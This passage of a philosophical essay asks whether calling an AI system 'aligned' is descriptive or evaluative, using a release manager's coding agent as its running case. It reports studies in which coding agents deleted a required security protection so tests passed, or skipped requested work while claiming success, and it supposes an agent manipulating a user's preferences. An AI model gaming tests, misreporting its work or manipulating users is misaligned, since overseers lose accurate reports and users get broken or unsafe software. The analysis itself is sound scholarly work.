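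People also disagree about how much say each person should have. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that takes up Gabriel's proposal, draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. On that theory, a family that drinks from the river should presumably have more say over the plant's record-keeper than someone who owns a few shares in the company. One person, one vote would give them equal say. Nobody can choose between these procedures from the word "fair" alone, so whoever picks one needs a further normative premise to justify it.

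Moving a normative premise can still be progress. People who will never agree about abortion often agree about how to elect the parliament that legislates on it. But a procedure is easier to agree on than to carry out fairly. LaCroix doubts that any real process could be fully legitimate, since people with more power, expertise or information will have more influence over it. Current training methods may fall even further short. According to a summary by the research group MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions for AI all fail to make a system's morally controversial outputs politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree. If they are right, systems trained in these ways are probably not aligned in Gabriel's sense on the questions where his proposal matters most.

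His proposal doesn't help someone who wants "aligned" to be descriptive, because nobody can say which principles "aligned with the principles that a fair process would produce" refers to without a view about fairness. If "aligned" instead means "aligned with the principles that the citizens' assembly adopted in May", anyone can look up those principles, including people who think the organisers rigged the process.

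### Alignment relative to each principal

LaCroix starts from the economics of delegation, which studies what happens when a principal hires an agent whose aims or information differ from the principal's. On his account, misalignment is always relative to some principal or group of principals, so a model may be well aligned for one and badly aligned for another. He discusses software that uses past arrests to predict where crime will occur. It might suit a police department but work against residents of heavily policed districts, who have little chance to correct it.

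LaCroix thinks it is incoherent to call a sufficiently complex system simply "aligned", meaning aligned for all relevant principals and in every respect. He makes an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, because its goal is easy to formalise and few people have a direct stake in it.

This approach removes the normative premise from claims that name their principals. "The software is aligned with the department and misaligned with the residents" combines two descriptions, and anyone can assert it without ranking the two parties. But a city council deciding whether to buy the software has to rank them, or at least weigh what each wants. LaCroix accepts this, which is why he treats alignment as a problem for institutions to manage. The value judgement is then part of the council's decision, and the council can make it without disputing either description.

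A value judgement can also come in earlier, when somebody decides which principals to mention. LaCroix counts as principals the people who build, sell, use or regulate a system and also anyone it affects. A better lock affects burglars and is misaligned with what they want, but no safety inspector would report that, because inspectors don't think burglars' wishes about locks deserve attention. If an inspector left the residents out of a report on the policing software for the same reason, every sentence in it could be true and the council would still be badly misinformed.

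## Deciding what a person wants when the instruction is unclear

People who agree that an AI system should serve a particular person, H, may still disagree about what H wants. The argument for a descriptive definition depends on the assumption that what H wants is a psychological fact about H. That is plausible when H wants oranges, but less obvious when H hasn't thought through the consequences of an instruction.

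### Three readings of one instruction

Nadia manages software releases. On Wednesday she tells a coding agent, "Make all the tests pass before Friday's release." One test is failing. It checks that a website keeps the same session identifier, the code it uses to recognise a visitor, after the visitor logs in. The new version of the software deliberately issues a fresh identifier at login, so that an attacker who planted the old one can't use it to get into the account. The test is therefore wrong, but Nadia hasn't looked at it or at the software. She also doesn't know that the company's old billing program can't handle fresh identifiers, and that the new version will lock some customers out over the weekend.

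The agent could act on any of three readings:

- Literally, Nadia asked for every test to pass by Friday. Deleting the security feature achieves that.
- She presumably intended the software to work and the tests to confirm it. On this reading, the agent should correct the test, keep the feature and release on Friday.
- If she learned about the billing program, she would want to postpone the release until someone had updated it.

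A real agent has done something close to deleting the feature. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) study coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. In one, an agent removed a protection of this kind, which the description required it to preserve, and reported that all the tests passed. Their program translates the description and the tests separately into a formal language, then tries to prove that no software could satisfy both. It detected up to 72.8 per cent of the conflicts they had planted and proved up to 51.1 per cent. Such a proof doesn't establish whether the agent should follow the description or the tests. Biyani and Dvijotham stipulate that the description is authoritative, and they count "inconclusive" as the correct answer where the description doesn't determine the tested behaviour.

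Each reading of Nadia's instruction corresponds to a fact about her: what she said, what she meant, or what she would say if someone told her more. An observer can investigate all three without evaluating anything. The difficulty is deciding which one the phrase "what Nadia wants" refers to.

Ordinary understanding of language is usually enough to choose the intended reading over the literal one. A host whose guest says he could eat a horse doesn't need a theory of value to understand that the guest is very hungry. Some agents that seem to take a request too literally are actually satisfying only the part that tests check and disobeying the rest. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table as a library of reusable parts, and the written task ruled out a monolithic demo. In twelve runs the agents could check their work against 222 tests,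 and in eleven of those they passed at least 221. But in seven of the twelve, the demo application did work that the library was supposed to do. One agent delivered no library, though it reported that it had built the components.

Choosing between what Nadia intended and what she would endorse is harder. She had never heard of the billing program, so she had no intention about it. But she had never heard of the faulty test either, so even the "intended" reading is partly a guess about what she would have said if the agent had asked. Christiano thinks everyday talk of wanting already includes some idealisation of this kind. If someone tries to get Nadia what she wants but overlooks something that would completely change her mind, people would ordinarily say the helper had made a mistake.

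### When the agent should ask

The agent can ask Nadia instead of guessing, but questions take up her time. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident in its reading, a wrong guess would cause a loss of 10 units, and a question would cause a loss of 1 unit. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so the agent should ask. In general, if the agent is right with probability *p*, a mistake causes a loss of *L* and a question causes a loss of *c*, it should ask when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. With losses of 10 and 1, it should ask whenever it is less than 90 per cent confident. The calculation assumes that a correct guess causes no loss and that Nadia's answer removes all doubt.

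It also assumes that somebody has decided how to measure the damage. Suppose the 10 units include harm to customers. Nadia, who is thinking mainly about Friday, would count a mistake as only 3, but she would count it as 8 if she knew what would happen to the customers.

| How to measure the loss | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's present preferences | 3 | 0.6 | Guess |
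| Nadia's preferences if she knew about the customers | 8 | 1.6 | Ask |
| Everyone's interests | 10 | 2.0 | Ask |

The advice differs between rows, even though the agent's confidence and the burden of asking stay the same. Someone judging whether the agent is aligned *with Nadia* can ignore the last row, because Christiano's definition mentions only H. But the definition doesn't settle which of the first two rows to use, since both concern Nadia's preferences. A customer who asks whether the agent behaved well will use the last row and need a view about what is in people's interests.

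Real agents may also be poor judges of their own confidence. Biyani and Dvijotham had a language model judge whether tasks contained a conflict, taking the majority verdict of five attempts. The model could answer "inconclusive" but never did, and it reported no conflict in 39.8 per cent of the tasks where they had planted one. An agent that doesn't notice an ambiguity won't ask about it, whichever row it uses.

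### What Nadia would want if she knew more

Philosophers have developed the idea behind the middle row in detail, usually to explain what is good for a person. Peter Railton, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), imagines giving someone complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, along with faultless reasoning about means to ends. Railton then asks what this improved person would want his actual self to want. The reference to the actual self is necessary because the improved Nadia would want a warning about the billing program for the actual Nadia but not for herself, since she would already know about it.

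Richard Brandt proposed a similar test for "good". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that Brandt calls something good if a person would desire it after "value-free reflection". The person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts, using only the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt excluded evaluative language and the influence of prestigious people so that no one could introduce their own values into the procedure.

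These proposals support the view that idealised wants are still a descriptive matter. "This sugar would dissolve in water" describes the sugar, even if nobody ever puts it in water. "Nadia would postpone the release if she knew about the billing program" seems to describe Nadia in the same way, and the agent can test it by telling her. It may be impossible to test what she would want if she knew everything, but that wouldn't make a claim about it evaluative.

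The opposing argument is that nobody can spell out "informed", "rational" and "undistorted" without deciding which influences on a person's wants are good ones.

Even "informed", which seems the safest of the three, has a problem, because vivid information can change what people want without correcting any mistake. Someone who repeatedly pictures every stage of an operation may stop wanting it, although she already knew that it was safe and that she needed it. Brandt's procedure would then result in a refusal. If he accepts this result, his definition remains descriptive but is a doubtful guide to what she wants. If he says she pictured the operation *too* vividly, he needs a standard for how vividly a person ought to picture things.

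"Rational" can also become more demanding without anyone noticing. Railton requires only sound reasoning about means. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, summarises the improved person as "fully rational". Some readers will take that phrase to exclude worthless ends as well as bad planning. (Whether someone can have wants at all without being fairly rational is a separate problem.)

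"Undistorted" is the most difficult term. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and others have proposed "laundering" preferences to remove biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that nobody can decide which conditions to exclude without outside judgements about human flourishing. A defender might propose a factual test, under which a want is undistorted if the person keeps it after learning how she came to have it. But people can accept oppression even when they fully understand its effects on them, and anyone who still calls their wants distorted is relying on a view about what people should be able to want.

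The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone should idealise, that is, appeal to what a person would want if she were better informed. We have reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, a fresh battery couldn't make the reading more accurate. If what a person wants determines what is good for her, it is likewise unclear why what she would want if better informed should have more authority than what she actually wants. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, part of a later exchange, Enoch observes that philosophers who base normative facts on people's responses rarely let all of those responses count.

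One reply compares wants to colours. People judge a jacket's colour by how it looks in daylight, without having to believe that colour is independent of how things look. The comparison works for small corrections. Nadia wants customers to be able to use the site, so telling her about the billing program helps her see what she already wants to do about the release. Her aims determine which fact is relevant, but they may not determine how much she should reflect on whether to care about customers at all. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, but beyond this they have to choose which hypothetical versions of themselves to treat as authoritative.

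So a sentence about what a person would want can be descriptive if it includes the imagined change to that person, as in "the agent did what Nadia would have wanted if she had known about the billing program". "The agent did what Nadia truly wanted" often isn't descriptive, because the hearer has to decide which improved version of Nadia counts as the true one.

In the comments on Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that doing what H wants was only a moderate degree of alignment, and that satisfying H's "true/normative values" would be a much higher one. Christiano answered that, for him, adding "truly" or "normatively" to "values" was "just emphasis". Dai agreed that this explained much of their disagreement, but objected that "want" and "values" ordinarily refer to a person's current understanding of what she wants. He advised adding adjectives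 to prevent confusion.

Dai's advice was good, and "truly" and "normatively" also need separating. "Truly" can be mere emphasis, as in "truly square", while "normatively" concerns what a person *ought* to value. Dai noted that if there are moral facts, someone could correctly report how she wants her values to develop and still be wrong. An AI system might then warn her that her plan for reflection would lead her to the wrong values. If there are no such facts, it could only check whether she really wanted to follow the plan. Christiano doubted that the difference mattered for building AI, because what is good and what a person wants after idealisation seemed "pretty similar" to him. They may be similar for Nadia, but in the tyrant case they are similar only if information and reflection would stop the dictator from wanting to ruin his opponents, and he might know everything about their suffering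 and still want it.

### Intentions reconstructed after the event

Suppose the agent corrects the test, the release goes out, and customers complain all weekend. Nadia says she never wanted this. If the agent had postponed the release, she might have said she had clearly asked for Friday. Großmann argues that if people can decide afterwards what the intention was, misalignment becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure" that nobody can test, because every bad result confirms it.

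There may still have been a fact on Wednesday about what Nadia would have said if the agent had told her about the billing program. But by Monday the best witness is Nadia, and her account is hard to trust because she knows how things turned out and would rather blame the agent than herself.

Großmann's remedy is to set the target in advance. He compares this to negligence law, which judges conduct by what people could have known at the time. How well this works depends on the target Nadia sets. If the target is only the wording of her instruction, anyone can test the agent against it, but an agent that deletes the security feature would pass. She could add a list of exceptions, but she can't list a software problem she doesn't know about.

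Nadia would do better to write, "Do what I would approve of if I knew what you know when you act." That sets the standard on Wednesday, even though nobody can yet say exactly what would meet it, just as a will can leave money to "my grandchildren living at my death" before all of them are born. It also excludes hindsight, since it refers to what the agent knew when it acted. An auditor could test the agent by showing Nadia its notes on a decision before she learned the outcome and asking whether she approved.

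Fixing a target in advance can make claims of misalignment testable without making them descriptive. In a negligence case, for example, a court asks whether the defendant took *reasonable* care, and "reasonable" is evaluative even when the law adopted the standard long before the accident.

What Nadia wants can also change, and an AI system may cause the change. If the agent persuades her that session security is a passing fashion, it can delete the feature and do exactly what she now wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that defining alignment as satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what they come to want. Fixing the target on Wednesday avoids this problem, but Nadia may change her mind on Thursday for an excellent reason. The agent should follow an honest change of mind and ignore one that it produced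 by manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* and Großmann both leave Nadia without a way to tell these apart. Checking whether the agent told her the truth isn't enough, because carefully selected truths can also mislead.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think the effort to identify a person's preferences is misplaced. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a preference ranks options without recording why the person ranks them that way, so it gives little guidance about new situations. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and sometimes they have no preference to report. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which about half the participants made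 choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

If Nadia has no preference between a late release and a weekend of complaints, the agent has nothing to match on that point. This also affects whether the agent should ask her, because she may form a preference in response to the question, and different wording might have led her to form a different one. "What Nadia wants" is still descriptive, but there may sometimes be no fact for it to describe.

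Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent people's values along with the reasons behind them. Such a system might work out that a user who asks for help with his health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. They call these representations "thick models of value" and acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning general-purpose systems with the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what people want, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, considers the values behind a request and respects other people. The paper argues that current training is already closer to this than its usual description suggests. When annotators compare two answers, they typically judge which is more helpful or less harmful, and they may have no personal use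 for either.

An agent that met this ideal would keep the security feature and tell Nadia about the billing program. If she ordered it to expose her customers to attack anyway, it might refuse and still count as aligned, like the record-keeper at the chemical plant. Many people will prefer these verdicts to Christiano's. But an observer who calls the agent aligned in this sense is judging that it behaves as a good assistant should, which goes beyond reporting what Nadia wants.

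## Whether attributing wants and intentions presupposes standards of rationality

Anyone who asks what Nadia would want if she were better informed has to decide what counts as an improvement. A colleague who reports that she wants the release to go out on Friday doesn't have to decide that, but he still relies on her being fairly sensible, because he has to infer what she wants from what she says and does.

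Suppose Nadia presses the button marked "down" beside a lift. Her colleague concludes that she wants to go downstairs and believes the button calls the lift. Pressing it would also be sensible if she wanted to keep everyone on this floor and believed the button switches the lift off. Or she might want to go downstairs, believe the button switches the lift off, and press it anyway. Nothing her colleague has seen rules out this last possibility, but he doesn't consider it, because pressing the button would then make no sense.

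Some philosophers conclude that a standard of rationality is part of what it is to have wants. If so, claims about alignment might be normative because they are claims about wants, however carefully anyone defines "aligned".

### Davidson and Dennett

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a stranger's language or opinions. The stranger utters the same sentence whenever it rains. The interpreter takes it to mean "It's raining", but only because she assumes that he notices the weather and says what he thinks. If he were usually wrong about the weather, it might mean "It's snowing". She can't tell what he means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. She gets started by assuming that most of his beliefs are true and fit together, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought this applied even to very odd behaviour. Ludwig's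 *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* quotes his claim that understanding others requires finding "a great deal of reason and truth in them".

Davidson thought charity was more than a useful method. As *The Normativity of Intentionality* explains, he held that to have a mind is to have beliefs, wants and intentions that are for the most part rationally coherent, and he wrote of "the irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude". Someone can want to lose weight and still order the cake, because the rest of what she says and does makes sense. But on this view, a creature whose supposed wants and beliefs never fitted together would have no wants at all, not even irrational ones. Davidson also thought that interpreters try to see a person as loving what the interpreters themselves consider good, which goes beyond coherence.

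*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson infers these principles from the constraints on a successful interpreter. That inference is open to doubt. What an interpreter needs in order to identify wants and intentions may not be part of having them, just as the mercury doctors once needed to measure a fever was not part of the fever.

Daniel Dennett connected wants with rationality through the *intentional stance*, his name for a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. Someone using this method works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, then predicts that it will do what it ought to do in the light of those beliefs and wants. A person playing against a chess program can predict that it will move its threatened queen without seeing its code, because a player who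 wants to win ought to move the queen. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's view that anything this method predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder recommends something similar for language models and cites a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage that makes the idea precise. If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it acts as if it assigns probabilities to events and values to outcomes, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Those probabilities can count as its beliefs. An agent who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea isn't coherent enough, so an observer can't use the theorem to attribute beliefs or values to it.

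These views suggest an argument against the descriptive reading of "aligned":

1. "A is aligned with H" attributes wants to H and trying to A.
2. Whether such attributions are correct depends on standards of rationality.
3. A claim whose correctness depends on standards of rationality is normative.
4. So "A is aligned with H" is normative.

### Using a standard without endorsing it

The strongest reply is to deny step 3. Timothy Schroeder (2003), in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative*, distinguishes two features of a norm that people conflate. Its *categorisation scheme* sorts things into those that conform and those that don't, and its *force-maker* is whatever gives the norm its authority.

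Elizabethan England, for example, had laws about which ranks could wear which fabrics. A historian can use them to sort portraits into lawful and unlawful outfits without thinking that anybody ought to dress by rank. The laws still categorise clothes, although they no longer have any authority. Schroeder argues that, given this distinction, Davidson's theory is not normative. It uses rationality to sort creatures into those with minds and those without, without implying that anyone ought to be rational. In the same way, Nadia's colleague uses her coherence to choose between explanations. When he concludes that she wants to go downstairs, he hasn't said that she ought to go, or praised her for finding the right button.

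An interpretivist, someone with a view like Davidson's or Dennett's, can answer that rationality, unlike a dress code, can't be written down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that Davidson denied that strict laws connect mental states with each other or with physical states. If there is no list of rational patterns to check, the interpreter has to judge what would be reasonable for Nadia to do, which seems more like deciding whether a joke is funny than like consulting an old law.

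Interpreters may need standards of rationality to work out what someone wants, but that doesn't make their conclusions normative. A translator may need an ear for good English to translate a French letter, but her translation reports what the letter says and doesn't rate anyone's English. At most, the interpreters' need for such standards supports a claim about how people apply the word "wants", not about what it means.

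Some interpretivists might go further and insist that anyone who has wants is *answerable* to reason. On this view, if Nadia wants to release on Friday and knows that she must first correct the test, she ought either to correct it or to give up on Friday. Schroeder sketches what a truly normative version of Davidson's theory might look like, so he doesn't rule one out. But Papineau (1999) explains how the corresponding norms for beliefs could have a more ordinary source. He treats the main norms of judgement as advice about how to reach the truth, and thinks their force comes from whatever moral or personal reasons people have for valuing truth. Similarly, "take the 10.05 to reach Leeds by noon" can be good advice without creating a duty to go to Leeds.

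Even if an "ought" does come with Nadia's wants, that is an odd reason to call alignment claims evaluative. The same "ought" would apply to the dictator, who would have to take the necessary steps to ruin his opponents or stop wanting to, and saying so would not express approval of his plan. To interpret him, someone only needs to see why people want things like safety, revenge and admiration. She doesn't need to think that he should have them. This answers what looks like a more troublesome objection, that Davidson's remark about loving the good might mean an interpreter has to share some of the dictator's values.

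### Wants as causes

Functionalists deny step 2. They hold that a want is an internal state that people identify by its causes and effects. Thirst, for example, is the state that lack of water usually causes and that usually makes people drink when they believe there is water in front of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes a familiar view that fits this account, which is that people understand each other by using a theory about hidden causes, much as scientists do with other things they can't observe. If this is right, saying that Nadia wants to go downstairs is no more normative than saying that she has a virus.

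Interpretivists can reply that functionalists have tacitly built rationality into their list of effects. Thirst makes people drink what they *believe* is water, which is what a sensible thirsty person would do. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers accepts the general principle that someone who desires a thing will take actions that she believes will bring it about. He says this is "plausibly constitutive of what it is to believe and desire".

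A functionalist can accept the principle and deny that it contains a norm. A statement about what a state causes doesn't become a statement about what ought to happen just because the effects are sensible. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat can have a goal in a broad sense, such as bringing a room to 70 degrees. We can attribute that goal to the thermostat without crediting it with good judgement.

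Wants that don't lead to action are a harder problem. A smoker says she wants to give up, then lights another cigarette. The functionalist says that wanting to give up usually makes people stop unless something interferes, and that her craving interferes. But the functionalist must then explain why the craving is the interference and the wish to give up is the want, rather than the other way round. If the explanation is that giving up is the sensible thing to do, it relies on a norm again. To avoid this, functionalists need some other way to distinguish wants from interference.

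### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to separate an agent's preferences from its degree of rationality. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses people's behaviour to infer a *reward function*, a table of numbers representing how much they want each action in each situation. Researchers usually assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a program could infer without assuming how rational people are.

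They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p. The planner turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule specifying what the person does in every situation, and it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and confusion. A pair of p and R fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the observer sees. To make the observer's task easier, they also assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further watching would reveal nothing new.

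Take a man called Omar, who drinks tea at breakfast and coffee at lunch. At least three agents fit everything he does.

| Agent | Reward for the drink he takes | Reward for the other drink | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Fixed policy | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and always gives tea at breakfast, coffee at lunch |

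The rational Omar chooses what he likes. The anti-rational Omar hates tea at breakfast and coffee at lunch, and always picks the drink he hates. The Omar with the fixed policy has no preferences and simply follows the policy. The anti-rational version always exists, because the planner −p does with any reward function R what p would do with −R. Applied to −R, it therefore gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R). Since the planner with the fixed policy ignores rewards, an observer could also pair it with a reward function on which Omar wants only whisky.

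Scientists often face several explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits Omar can generate his policy, because one only has to run its planner on its reward function. So his policy can't be much more complex than the simplest explanation of it.
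2. The explanation with the fixed policy needs only the policy itself, a planner that repeats it, and a reward of zero. So it is hardly more complex than the policy.
3. It is therefore among the simplest explanations that fit. So is a version of the rational explanation that gives a reward of 1 to whatever Omar does and 0 to everything else.
4. The explanation people would actually accept is probably more complex, because it must also specify where he is biased and by how much.

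The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, since it adds only two minus signs. A program that selected explanations for their simplicity might therefore infer that Omar wants nothing, or that he wants to do everything he does, including making his mistakes. It would have no basis for inferring that he likes tea rather than hates it.

The first three steps depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short. Step 4 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such differences.

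### Norms or modelling choices

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with Omar's reward function as the "ought" and his behaviour as the "is".

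The comparison is misleading. Omar's liking for tea is a fact about him, like his height, and not an "ought". The difficulty is inferring two unknowns from their combined effect, which is common where no norms are involved. Someone who knows only that a rectangular field covers 12 hectares can't work out its length and width. She can if she assumes that fields in the area are three times as long as they are wide. That assumption may be false, but it isn't a claim about what shape fields should be. "People usually choose what they like" is likewise an assumption about how people work.

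Some of the assumptions do involve norms in the philosophical sense. A woman might refuse to fly although she knows that driving the same distance is more dangerous. She may particularly want not to die in a plane crash, or she may simply want to be safe but be too afraid to act on it. An observer could get evidence about her by asking whether she would take a pill that removed the fear, and whether she is glad or ashamed when she cancels a trip. But if he decides that she can't really want to avoid planes because the preference would be silly, he has put his own view of what is worth wanting into his account of what she wants.

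Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of choices between gambles. People disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. So two careful observers may describe the same person's wants differently because they have different standards of good reasoning. Their reports might still be descriptions, but readers would need to know which standard each observer used.

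Christiano's definition of alignment relies on the same division into wants and competence. The losing chess program counted as aligned on that definition, but someone could say that it is trying to lose and is good at it. The anti-rational explanation seems absurd for Omar, but less absurd for a machine that someone might have trained to lose.

Nadia's coding agent raises the problem in a more realistic form. Suppose it deletes the security feature so that the tests pass. If it was trying to do what Nadia wanted but misunderstood her, it is aligned and needs better judgement. If it was only trying to make the tests pass, and did so skilfully, it is misaligned. Its developer would naturally prefer the first explanation, and a rival company the second. If they have only the agent's behaviour to go on, each can keep its preferred explanation by changing its assumptions about the agent's competence.

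People make these assumptions more safely about one another than about language models. Nadia's colleague has wants of his own, had a similar upbringing to hers and can usually ask her what she meant. He has less reason to assume that a language model resembles him, even when it produces English sentences about its intentions.

### Attributing wants to language models

Some philosophers think that behaviour can nevertheless support such attributions. *AI Wellbeing* discusses an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023), in which language models controlled characters in a simulated town. One character began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and had many conversations about it during the day. The conversations look like steps in a plan if we attribute that goal to the character, and little else would unify them or explain why the party gradually took shape.

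Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that a system has beliefs and wants if attributing them to it, and assuming it is rational, explains its behaviour well. They emphasise that this view doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, and that very simple creatures could qualify. But a system also has to behave consistently enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a language model could represent the world internally and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and wants. For example, a model that recommends thrift or extravagance depending on how the question is worded may have no view about saving money.

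Goldstein and Lederman defend what they call "objective interpretationism". In a comment on the Substack of pauldfr, Goldstein compares wants with tectonic plates. Plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them, and it includes them if they help to explain the geological data. For psychology, he suggests, the data are behaviour. This makes wants as real as plates and weakens the argument that wants are normative. Choosing the best theory involves standards for good explanations, but geologists use such standards too. If using them made claims about wants normative, it would also make claims about plates normative.

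Chalmers offers a way to discuss these cases without deciding whether language models have minds. In an abstract for a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a system has a quasi-belief if it meets interpretivists' conditions for a belief, whether or not those conditions are enough for a real one. He says, for instance, that Anthropic's Claude seems to have had a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

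Someone who doubts that machines have minds can therefore still ask whether a model is quasi-trying to do what its operator wants. But this question still presupposes a standard of rationality. Quasi-wants depend on how well an observer can interpret the system's behaviour, and the observer has to decide how much sense that behaviour must make.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns observers who see only behaviour. In an appendix, they suggest that information about how someone makes decisions might help, and illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She calls his bet, so they compare hands. Either of two wants, which are exact opposites in this game, would explain her call. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't hold those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob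 by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he does hold them.

One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read her procedure could tell what she wanted, as long as the part labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that, but brains and the internal states of neural networks don't have labels.

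Researchers can sometimes work out what a network's internal states represent. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network on the board game Othello and then trained a *probe*, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activity so that it represented a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represented the board and used that representation to choose its moves.

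Chalmers would like to extend such methods until researchers can log a system's thoughts. A chess program's log might record that the program has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning with a certain queen move, and therefore adopts the goal of making that move. He revives a project that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and working out from them what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Nobody has such information about a human being, but engineers can inspect nearly everything in a neural network.

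Goals are harder to find than pieces on a board. Li and colleagues could train their probe because they already knew where the pieces were. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew. If they label those examples by watching what the systems do and asking what would make sense of it, their assumptions about rationality get built into the probe. Chalmers himself says it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information about them. Another method finds patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, but knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify a goal. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system whose goal is not to kill humans.

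Language models also write out reasoning that may mention their goals, but as Chalmers notes, this reasoning often misrepresents how they reached an answer. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers should start with behaviour, because current tools for examining a network's internals can't reliably identify beliefs, desires and intentions on their own.

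Better tools might remove much of the uncertainty. They could show whether a system compares possible results before it acts or just follows a fixed list, which would distinguish the rational Omar from the one with no preferences. They could also show whether Nadia's agent had represented why she asked for the tests to pass. Researchers would then have less need to assume that the agent was generally sensible.

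Even engineers who knew everything about a machine would need one principle of rationality to say what it wants. Suppose they find a number inside a robot that rises as the robot approaches a staircase, and the robot always takes the action that makes the number lowest. Almost anyone would say that the robot is trying to avoid the stairs. No further fact about the robot would rule out the alternative, that it longs to fall downstairs and perversely keeps away. We rule that out by the principle that agents generally act in ways they take to promote what they want, which is part of what "want" means.

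So the standard that internal measurements can't replace is very modest. It works as Schroeder describes, sorting systems by what they are steering towards without implying that they ought to steer well or towards anything good. "A is trying to do what H wants" therefore remains descriptive, provided the observer doesn't decide what H wants by asking what would be worth wanting.

The developer and the rival company could give Nadia's agent similar tasks without the faulty tests. If it now leaves the security feature alone, and its understanding of her purpose hasn't changed, it was probably trying to satisfy the tests. This inference depends on the agent being about equally competent in both sets of tasks. The companies could debate whether it is, and check, without first agreeing on how a coding agent ought to behave.

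## Whether a misaligned AI system is malfunctioning

Suppose the comparison goes against the developer, and Nadia's agent was probably only ever trying to pass the tests. Nadia will say that it failed. She is saying more than that its aim didn't match her wishes, because a thing fails only if it was *supposed* to do what it didn't do. A lock that stays shut against a burglar doesn't do what he wants, but nothing is wrong with the lock.

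The *proper function* of an artifact or organ is what it is for, and it *malfunctions* when it fails to perform that function. A flood barrier that sticks open has malfunctioned, but a river that floods a village hasn't, because a river has no proper function. Engineers often report malfunctions without seeming to moralise. So if misalignment is a kind of malfunction, Nadia could call her agent's misalignment a failure and still be describing the agent, provided that proper functions are facts and that "malfunction" isn't a value judgement. Philosophers dispute both conditions.

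### Where functions come from

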